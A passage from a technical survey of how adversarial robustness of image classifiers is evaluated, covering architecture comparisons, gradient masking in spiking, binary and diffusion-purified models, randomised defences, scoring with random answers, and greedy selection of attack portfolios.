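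Mahmood and colleagues also found that the pair resisted attackers without access to the weights. Under the RayS attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's. When the attacker trained a surrogate on the pair's outputs, its accuracy was 57%. The best surrogate was another transformer, and the convolutional ones they tried did worse. These results are useful for understanding outside attackers, but the SAGA results had already shown that most of the surviving images have adversarial images nearby.

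### Architecture and training on the leaderboard

Leaderboards of adversarially trained models can mislead readers about the effect of architecture. On *RobustBench*, the leading CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 is a WideResNet with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best pure transformer is an XCiT, which computes attention between channels instead of between patches, and it has 57.58%. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a Swin transformer, which computes attention within local windows, leads with 59.68%. The models also differ in training data and methods, so these results don't show that convolution suits small images and attention suits large ones.

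Pairs from a single study are more informative because they are more likely to share a training method. *RobustBench* includes such pairs from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). The convolutional network in each pair is a ConvNeXt, a ResNet redesigned to resemble Swin.

| Study and model size | Transformer | ConvNeXt |
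|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study*, large | Swin, 59.56% | 58.48% |
| *A Comprehensive Study*, base | Swin, 56.16% | 55.82% |
| Singh and colleagues, base | ViT, 54.66% | 56.14% |
| Singh and colleagues, smallest | ViT, 48.08% | 49.46% |

The differences are 1.5 points or less, and the transformer scores higher in one study and the convolutional network in the other. Training makes a much larger difference. On the same leaderboard, four Swin-B models without added components score from 38.30% to 56.16%, and three ResNet-50s score from 26.24% to 34.96%. Even the smallest ConvNeXt scores 14 points above the best of these ResNet-50s, so convolutional networks differ more from one another than a modern one differs from a transformer.

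The categories also overlap. Singh and colleagues improved both ConvNeXts and ViTs by replacing the first step, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. They report that this small change and the training method both significantly affected robustness. The modified ConvNeXts were the most robust under the ℓ∞ limit used in training, while the modified ViTs kept more of their robustness under ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, which weren't used in training. The more robust architecture can therefore depend on the threat model, even when the training is similar.

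### When the activation function makes the difference

Some differences that look architectural come from a single component. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer without any adversarial images. They added a penalty on the gradient of the loss instead. For a small change δ with no value above ε,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta \le L(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$$

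so a model whose gradient has a small ℓ1 norm can't gain much loss from a small change. Earlier attempts with convolutional networks had given weak results on ImageNet. The Swin model reached 51.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and took five passes through the network per batch instead of eight.

A controlled test suggests that Swin's advantage comes from its activation function, which each unit applies to its input, rather than from the transformer architecture. ResNets normally use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Swin uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, replaced every ReLU with a smooth function, and retrained it briefly to recover its ordinary accuracy. They then gave the ReLU and smooth versions the same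 further training. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version lost ordinary accuracy sharply and gained almost no robustness. The GELU version reached almost the same accuracy, with and without attack, as it did under adversarial training.

Shrinking gradients is a reason to suspect gradient masking, but the available checks are reassuring for ℓ∞ changes. The 51.58% comes from AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on gradients alone, and accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew. The penalty relies on the loss being nearly linear, an approximation that becomes less accurate for larger changes. Consistent with this, the model trailed adversarial training by 0.4 points at ε = 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255.

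### Larger drops under ℓ2 on ImageNet

This Swin model stands out in the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, who ran a larger set of gradient-based attacks on ten ImageNet models. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images at an ℓ2 limit of 3. None of these models had been trained against ℓ2 changes. The last three rows are models by Singh and colleagues, each a ConvNeXt or a ViT.

| Model | AutoAttack | Larger portfolio | Drop in points | Drop as a share of AutoAttack's score |
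|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, gradient penalty | 20.3% | 15.5% | 4.8 | 24% |
| XCiT transformer | 27.5% | 25.6% | 1.9 | 7% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 26% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.9 | 21% |
| Singh and colleagues, first | 34.3% | 31.3% | 3.0 | 9% |
| Singh and colleagues, second | 31.6% | 27.4% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Singh and colleagues, third | 31.4% | 27.5% | 3.9 | 12% |

The remaining three models are ResNets that scored under 3% and dropped by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

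AutoAttack missed over five times as many points on the Swin model as on the ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 had only 4.3 points to lose. As a share of AutoAttack's score, the two drops are almost the same, at 24% and 21%, so the difference in points doesn't suggest that AutoAttack is weaker on transformers.

The other transformer, the XCiT, is stronger evidence against an architectural explanation because it had the smallest proportional drop of all ten models. Scionis and colleagues also compared AutoAttack with the best results from their whole attack pool across all values of ε, with 100% meaning that it matched them throughout. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack's scores on the ImageNet models ranged from 93.7% on the Swin to 97.8% on the XCiT.

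The level of robustness doesn't fully explain the drops either, because the XCiT started out more robust than the Swin and lost less. At a fixed limit, a slightly better attack succeeds on the images whose smallest known change was just over that limit, so the drop depends on how many such images a model has as well as on how much better the attack is. The gradient penalty may have made this Swin model harder for AutoAttack under ℓ2, but the effects of training and architecture can't be separated using a single model. Under ℓ∞ at 4/255, the larger portfolio did no better than AutoAttack on the Swin, leaving 54.1% compared with AutoAttack's 53.9%.

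The stronger attacks hardly changed the ranking. Two of Singh and colleagues' models swapped places by a single image, and the Swin's lead over the ResNet-50 fell from 16 points to 12. Changing the norm, which changes the threat model rather than the kind of attack, had a far greater effect. Under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit, the WideResNet scores 45.2% and the XCiT 46.0%, but the XCiT leads by 21 points under ℓ2 and by 27 under ℓ1.

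Changing ε can also reverse the ranking of two models. The Swin leads the WideResNet by almost 9 points at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 but falls behind at larger limits. A likely reason is that the gradient penalty protects best against small changes to the image.

### Different attacks on models with similar training

If an attack works better on one architecture, it should overestimate the other's robustness by more, even when both were trained the same way. Results from gradient-based attacks give some hint of this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared ten-step PGD with AutoAttack on three adversarially trained ImageNet models. Accuracy was higher under PGD than under AutoAttack by 5.0 points on a ResNet-50, 3.1 on a Swin-B and 1.8 on a Swin-L. PGD alone would therefore have understated the Swin-L's lead over the ResNet-50 by about three points.

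However, the ResNet-50 came from a different study and was trained differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of architecture. The AutoAttack scores match the leaderboard's exactly, but the ordinary accuracies differ from the leaderboard's by up to 0.7 points, which suggests that the two attacks ran on different samples of images. That alone could produce a gap of just over a point between the two Swins.

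The base-size ConvNeXt and Swin from *A Comprehensive Study* are a closer match. In Oe and colleagues' tests, both models scored far higher under Square Attack and Superpixel Attack than under AutoAttack, but the gap was only about a point larger for the ConvNeXt. Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack by almost exactly the same amount on Djilani and colleagues' large convolutional network and large transformer.

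The claim that different architectures fail under different attacks therefore holds mainly for undefended models under weak attacks, where one gradient step or a label-only search can show a large lead that doesn't exist. With similar adversarial training, the overestimates in these tests differ by about a point, which is still enough to reverse a close ranking, as it did for the base-size pair. The most closely matched pairs also have similar designs, so a plain ViT and an old-style ResNet with identical training might differ more.

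## Models that hide their gradients or randomise their answers

When convolutional networks and transformers were trained similarly, attacks overestimated their robustness by amounts that differed by only about a percentage point. The differences are much larger when part of a model's design disrupts the attack. Some designs hide the gradient, which weakens PGD, and others randomise the model's answers, which weakens search-based attacks. A model that does both can score above 90% under AutoAttack and still be easy to fool.

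### Spiking networks

Neurons in a spiking network pass on only zeros and ones. Each neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps and sends a 1 when the total passes a threshold. The output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Researchers train these networks by using a smooth bump in place of the derivative on the backward pass, much as BPDA does. (The usual name for the bump is "surrogate gradient", but it has nothing to do with surrogate models.) A common choice is

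$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

where u is the neuron's distance from its threshold and α sets the sharpness. With α = 2, the bump has a height of 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 20, the heights are 10 and 0.01. A sharp bump is closer to the real jump, but it gives almost no signal for neurons far from their thresholds. A flat bump gives a signal everywhere, but a less accurate one.

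Many evaluations attack a network with the same bump used to train it. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that this can make the attack ineffective. They again apply the per-image rule, trying bumps of several shapes and widths on each picture until one succeeds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the bump's sharpness, α, during the attack in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*. They track each neuron's average distance from its threshold and make α inversely proportional to it.

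The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all measured with the same version of PGD. Both networks had adversarial training, but one uses leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons and the other uses parallel spiking neurons (PSN).

| Derivative used in the attack | LIF network | PSN network |
|---|---|---|
| HART, an earlier method | 79.5% | 43.4% |
| The bump used in training | 75.1% | 78.6% |
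| Adaptive sharpness | 88.4% | 98.6% |

HART makes the PSN network look much more robust than the other network, but the adaptive attack fools it on almost every picture. HART's derivation assumes a different kind of neuron, which probably explains why it did so badly against PSN. However, when the network encoded its input at random, HART succeeded slightly more often than the adaptive attack, at 63.6% compared with 62.8%.

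Short tests can also mislead researchers about which attack is stronger. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a bump that depends on the neurons' potentials. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 100 iterations, attacks using this bump succeeded on 69% of pictures, compared with 75% for attacks using the bump from training. They suggest that earlier comparisons, which ran only ten iterations, favoured methods whose loss rises quickly at first. Even with the adaptive method, success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations.

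### Binary and low-precision networks

A binary network restricts its weights to +1 and −1 and keeps only the sign of each neuron's value, so it has the same missing derivative. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggests a second possible cause of gradient masking. In one binary network, the logits were about four times as large as in comparable networks, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient. Rescaling the logits fixes that problem but not the missing derivative.

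In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), binary networks kept more accuracy than full-precision ones under PGD, even with 20 restarts. Attacks that didn't use the target network's gradients then reduced accuracy more than PGD had, which revealed gradient masking. Varying the perturbation size ε had shown nothing unusual, so that check alone would have missed the masking.

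A verifier can sometimes compute the robust accuracy of a small binary network exactly. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that scored well under the PGD attack used to train them but poorly under an exact verifier. On one small network, a smoother stand-in for the derivative raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

Milder rounding has less clear effects. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that networks with 2-bit and 4-bit numbers kept more accuracy than 32-bit networks at small ε but lost it faster as ε grew. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a study in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but notes that the study only reused existing attacks. Scores like these don't show whether rounding made the networks more robust or the attacks weaker.

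A simple way to check whether low precision hides a network's gradient is to attack a full-precision copy and test the altered inputs on the low-precision version. *AERIAL* (2026) did this with networks that classify recordings of brain activity rather than pictures. An 8-bit network had 22.57% accuracy under direct attack and 22.78% on recordings altered by attacking its full-precision version. The close agreement suggests that 8-bit rounding didn't hide the gradient there, so low precision doesn't always cause masking.

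### A denoising front end that defeats PGD

The design of a spiking or binary network shows that a derivative is missing, but in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a model that defeats PGD although every part of it has a derivative. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, called the backbone. The denoiser is a stack of convolutional layers with a skip connection that carries the picture past them, and its output stays close to its input.

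They froze the backbone and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch (one pass through the training data), with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Robust CIFAR models usually need dozens of epochs, so there was little reason to expect real robustness. Yet a ResNet-18 with the denoiser in front kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, compared with 91% on unaltered images. Without the denoiser, PGD reduced the same ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. Auto-PGD and FAB together lowered the accuracy of the model with the denoiser to 75%.

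BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. The denoiser barely changes the picture, so the attack can ignore it on the backward pass and use the backbone's gradient. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced accuracy to 1%. The training recipe had the same effect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with both vision transformers and convolutional backbones, so the failure comes from the added component and its training.

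Boytsov and colleagues document the effect but don't establish why the gradient is misleading. Skip connections normally help gradients pass through a network, and numerical checks revealed no fault. Perhaps training against PGD made the denoiser disrupt PGD's search, as single-step training can disrupt a single-step attack.

The evidence for gradient masking is strong. Accuracy stayed above zero at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other. A version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs was also a far stronger attack than ordinary PGD. On three adversarially trained networks without front ends, it was weaker, leaving accuracy 9 to 13 points higher than ordinary PGD did.

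### A random choice among three models

Square Attack would be enough to expose a single model with this front end. Boytsov and colleagues therefore trained three and picked one at random each time the model ran. Their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 separate the effect of the front end from that of the random choice:

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
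| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of these two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and the random choice stops only Square Attack. A portfolio containing both attacks still works against a model with either change alone, giving a worst-case accuracy of at most 2%, but it fails against a model with both changes. Combining attacks helps because they fail for different reasons, but a single model can have defences that make all of them fail.

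Square Attack fails here because the margins it compares may come from different networks, so it can reject changes that help the attack. PGD doesn't have this problem on the three plain networks. They share an architecture, so a step that fools one usually helps against the others.

AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, and it prints a warning recommending that version when it detects random answers. The randomised version runs only Auto-PGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Averaging removes the noise caused by switching between networks, but it doesn't correct the misleading gradients that each network produces here. The version leaves out Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues added it by hand.

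Averaging helps an attack when the gradients are sound. Another test used a random choice among a ResNet, a wide ResNet and a transformer, all with adversarial training at 4/255 and no front ends. Under ordinary PGD, the random mixture kept 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 47% for the separate networks. AutoAttack with averaging reduced the mixture's accuracy to 42%.

The largest overestimates came from adversarially training the backbone before adding the front end. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 for a random choice of three such models. Each row uses a backbone trained at a different ε.

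| ε in backbone training | No attack | Auto-PGD with averaging | Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The adaptive attack is a simple transfer attack that runs Auto-PGD on the backbone without the denoiser, then tries the resulting images on the complete model. The results show that AutoAttack overestimated the first model's robust accuracy by at least 72.6 points, even though it included Square Attack. The ranking also reverses, with the model that AutoAttack put first coming last. The tests used 500 images, so each figure could be off by a few points, which is too little to explain these differences.

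A score of 90.8% would have been almost 20 points above the best RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 that Boytsov and colleagues list. The leaderboard doesn't accept randomised models, but researchers who run AutoAttack on their own models may not know about this problem.

Other designs can both hide their gradients and randomise their answers. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a training method that makes gradients sparser, along with neurons that fire with some probability instead of at a fixed threshold. These changes may make the network more robust, but they could also weaken both gradient-based and search-based attacks. A convincing test would need to use adaptive bumps and average over the random firing.

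### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A published defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" also combines randomness with a step that masks the gradient. It gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then merges the classifiers' scores:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
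2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The result for a class depends on at most two layers at a time, and a small change to the picture can switch which two. The gradient therefore gives no information about most of the layers that an attack needs to influence.

The defence seemed promising because AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Large changes made by following its gradients also looked to people like the target class, as they often do for robust models. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy to 10.9% using known techniques. The table shows how each change to the attack helped, at ε = 8/255:

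| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one using Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The copy without CrossMax takes a plain average of the layers' scores, so every layer contributes to its gradient. On CIFAR-10, switching to this copy lowered accuracy more than any other change.

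Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that could have exposed the weak evaluation earlier. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was sure to have an adversarial image nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures. This check doesn't require a stronger attack, because the tester already knows that an adversarial image exists.

Their own first evaluation contained an error in the other direction. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured ε from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. They now save the final images and check them against the originals with a separate program. Without such a check, an attack can appear to succeed only because it changed the picture more than the threat model allows.

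### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a well-known defence, adds random noise to each picture, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes.

Computing the gradient through all these steps normally requires storing each step's intermediate results. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2 GB model can take up to 25 GB of memory. The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, an approximation that needs less memory, and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

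Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. The attack saves only the picture and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards one step at a time, reloading the saved picture, recomputing the step and multiplying the gradient by the step's derivative. This takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

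They tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks in the table average 20 gradients per step:

| Purifier | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, continuous diffusion | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 random steps towards pictures to which its network assigns a higher likelihood. Its designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function, so the fairest comparison is between the 49.8% and 6.1% in the table, rather than with the original 54.9%.

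BPDA overestimated the accuracy of all three purifiers under attack by at least 41 to 44 points, so it still ranked them correctly. But comparing these BPDA results with PGD results for an adversarially trained classifier would be badly misleading, because PGD usually overestimates such a classifier's accuracy by only a few points.

The method that broke Boytsov and colleagues' front end fails against diffusion purifiers because they change the picture too much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that simple filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, while diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to pictures that haven't been attacked. Ignoring the purifier on the backward pass is therefore a poor approximation of its derivative. Surviving BPDA is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack approximated the defence's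 derivative well.

An attack's strength depends on averaging over random draws as well as on exact gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 69.04% accuracy for DiffPure with one random draw per attack step and 55.96% with ten, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. *ADBM* (2024) combined exact gradients with many draws and reported 45.83% for a version of DiffPure, close to Du and colleagues' figure. *TARO* (2026) reported 0.0% for another version, but its attack falls outside the usual ℓp limits, so that figure belongs to a different threat model.

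### What robust accuracy means when answers are random

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a model always gives the same picture the same label. If the label also depends on random draws r, the definition has to state what the attacker knows. An attacker who must choose the picture before the draws can achieve

$$R_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \Pr_r\left[f(x', r) = y_i\right]$$

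An attacker who knows the draws in advance can choose a different picture for each one:

$$R_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x', r) = y_i\right]\right]$$

A model's robust accuracy can never be higher when the attacker knows its random draws than when the draws are unknown. Liu and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers lose most of their robustness when the attacker knows every draw, and concluded that the purifiers mostly evade attacks instead of removing the adversarial changes from the image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites robust accuracy of 16.8% when the draws are known and 45.83% when they are unknown. The lower figure matters in practice only if an attacker can predict the random numbers.

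Du and colleagues use a third definition, in which they average the model's logits over many runs and choose the class with the highest average. This makes the model's answers almost deterministic, so an image it gets right on 60% of runs usually counts as fully correct instead of 0.6 correct. Averaging 50 runs lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% in their Auto-PGD test at 8/255, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Two papers could therefore report scores almost eight points apart for the same model and the same altered images.

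If a model randomises its answers, counting a picture as broken after a single wrong answer makes the model's accuracy score too low. A model that gets a picture right on 95% of runs has a 0.6% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row, so an attack that checks the label at every step may record a success by luck. The paper that introduced *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they scored that attack's final images with new random draws.

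The same problem affects the worst-case score over several attacks. The lowest of many noisy results for each picture tends to be low partly by chance, so adding attacks would lower the score even if they did nothing. One solution is to choose the most damaging altered image with one set of runs and score it with a fresh set.

### How many runs a fair score needs

The number of runs depends on the definition and on the number of test images. For the average accuracy of a single run, with n images and k runs of each, randomness in the answers adds a standard error of at most 50/√(nk) percentage points:

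| Images | Runs of each | Largest standard error from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 points |

One run may therefore be enough on a full test set, but not on the small samples researchers often have to use when a defence is slow. More runs also can't remove the error from testing only a few images. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests ten times, but on 100 images, so their 10.9% figure has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of images alone.

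Scores based on averaged answers need more runs for images that the model gets right only about half the time. If a model gets an image right on 60% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs is still wrong about 25% of the time, and a vote over 51 runs about 7%. If it gets the image right on 90% of runs, 11 runs are almost always enough. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues' scores for DiffPure ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per image. With 50 runs per image, the scores ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%, a difference of two images. Du and colleagues chose 50 runs for CIFAR-10 as a compromise between stability and computing time.

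These scoring runs are separate from the random draws averaged during the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack needed many draws per step, but that using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement. They also attacked pictures that the model had misclassified without any attack, because the model might label them correctly on another run. Scoring takes much less computation than attacking, since it needs no gradients. For the energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to score saved images and 13 minutes to run the full evaluation.

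## Choosing the attacks and dividing the computing budget

Du and colleagues' evaluation of the energy-based purifier takes 13 minutes per image, so running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 90 days. Anyone comparing several models with limited computation has to decide which attacks to run and for how long.

Each option is an attack paired with a run length, such as "Auto-PGD for 100 iterations". For a set of options S, let F(S) be the share of images on which at least one option fools the model. If the model labels all the unaltered images correctly, its worst-case score is 1 − F(S). The task is to find the set with the largest F(S) that fits the budget. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of options, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

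### Diminishing returns and greedy selection

An image counts only once, however many attacks fool it. If adding an attack to a small portfolio fools ten new images, adding it to a larger portfolio that contains the small one can fool at most ten new images. The extra attacks may already fool some of those ten, and the larger portfolio still fools every image the small one does. This property, called diminishing returns or submodularity, holds when the attacks run separately and always give the same result on the same image.

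Greedy selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the option with the most newly fooled images per iteration. In this invented example, four attacks are available, and the last three columns give the number of new images per 100 iterations at each stage:

| Attack | Iterations | Images fooled | At the start | After A | After A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | – | – |
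| B | 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | – |
| D | 200 | 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 200 iterations, greedy selection picks A and then C, which together succeed on seven images. The best choice is B and C, which succeed on eight. A looks best on its own, but the images it succeeds on overlap with those of both B and C.

Greedy selection can't do much worse than this. Suppose that the best set costs T iterations and fools a share F* of the images, while the portfolio so far fools a share F. Adding the whole best set would raise the total to at least F*, a gain of at least F* − F for T iterations. At least one member of that set must therefore gain (F* − F)/T or more per iteration by itself, because no member gains less when it is added first. Greedy selection takes the best rate available, so a run of t iterations closes at least a fraction t/T of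 the gap:

$$F^* - F_{\text{new}} \le \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\left(F^* - F_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Once the runs total T iterations, the greedy portfolio falls short of F* by less than F*/e. It therefore fools at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of images fooled by the best set of the same total length. In the example, the best set fools eight images, and 63% of eight is just over five, so the greedy portfolio must fool at least six.

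### AutoAE

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* turns this procedure into a program called AutoAE. The program takes one model, a set of labelled images, a pool of attacks and a cap on total iterations. It adds attack runs greedily until no run improves the success rate or the next one would exceed the cap. If the same attack appears twice, it then deletes the shorter run.

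The 63% guarantee applies to the model and images used to build the portfolio. It is also relative to the best set of attacks with the same total iterations as AutoAE's set, which may be far below the cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 iterations, one attack fools a single image in 10 iterations, and another fools 90 images but needs all 1,000. The first fools slightly more images per iteration, so AutoAE picks it. The second then no longer fits, and AutoAE stops with one image fooled instead of 90. AutoAE would avoid this if it tried the options that still fit and compared the result with the best single attack.

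Under a second guarantee, with no cap, AutoAE needs at most four times the smallest possible average number of iterations to fool an image. The formula for this average sums the share of unfooled images over infinitely many iterations, so the average is infinite for every portfolio if even one image has no adversarial image within ε. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for a model with any true robustness.

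AutoAE built one portfolio of attacks for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 5,000 training images, with a cap of 1,000 iterations. The portfolios, run unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, matched or beat AutoAttack on all of them and lowered accuracy below the best known figure on 29. The models used to build the portfolios ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, so the choice of attacks carried over well to stronger models.

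Most of the improvements were small, with AutoAE's score within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's on 39 of the 45 defences. The largest difference was 3.28 points, on a CIFAR-10 model tested under ℓ2, and the next largest was 1.44 points, on an ImageNet model by Wong and colleagues. The second difference changed a ranking. The Wong model scored 0.9 points higher than one by Salman and colleagues under AutoAttack, but 0.2 points lower under AutoAE. It was still 0.26 points lower when AutoAE ran on all 50,000 ImageNet test images instead of 5,000.

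AutoAE's designers report that a portfolio built specially for the top CIFAR-10 model lowered its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general portfolio. This result also needs independent confirmation. The special portfolio uses only 664 iterations of familiar attacks from the same pool. A 20-point drop from changing their run lengths would be remarkable, particularly as AutoAttack and others had not lowered accuracy nearly as far.

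An earlier automatic method, described in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), runs attacks in a chain. Each attack starts from the previous one's output, and the picture is moved back within ε if the combined change is too large. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates, chooses the attacks, their order and their run lengths. On a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a chain using 800 gradients left 49.18% accuracy, compared with 49.25% for AutoAttack, which uses 4,850 by the paper's count. On two ImageNet models under ℓ∞, the chain lowered accuracy by about two points more than AutoAttack did. The greedy guarantee doesn't cover chains, because an attack's result then depends on the attacks run before it.

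*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches for a new attack for each defence, built from reusable parts. This can work better on models that a fixed portfolio of attacks tests poorly, but different models are then tested with different attacks.

### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best known result

Greedy selection requires reliable information about each attack, which published comparisons often don't provide. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counted the passes, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the best adversarial image found.

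Their measure, called optimality, uses the whole curve of accuracy against ε. For every image they take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, which gives the lowest known curve. Let ε₀ be the point where this curve reaches zero, ρ(0) the accuracy on unaltered images, and Area the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

$$\text{optimality of attack } a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{Area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{Area}_{\text{best}}}$$

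An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ(0) throughout and scores 0%, while one that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%. If ρ(0) is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, the lowest known curve has an area of 3 and the attack's curve has an area of 3.6, its optimality is 5.4/6, or 90%. A high score doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because the score only compares it with the other attacks tested. If they all miss the same adversarial images, the best of them can still score 100%.

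No attack reached 100% when averaged over the models, which supports combining attacks. Versions of the same attack often differed more from each other than good attacks did. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one. Cinà and colleagues had to run it at a series of ε values to find the smallest change that fooled the model, and the restarts used up the budget before it reached the smaller values. The low score reflects a mismatch between the default setting and the test, so it doesn't show that the same code would fail at a single ε with enough computation.

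On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used the DLR loss. But the original scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, where AdvLib's version gave similar results, so the loss may not fully explain the gap on ImageNet.

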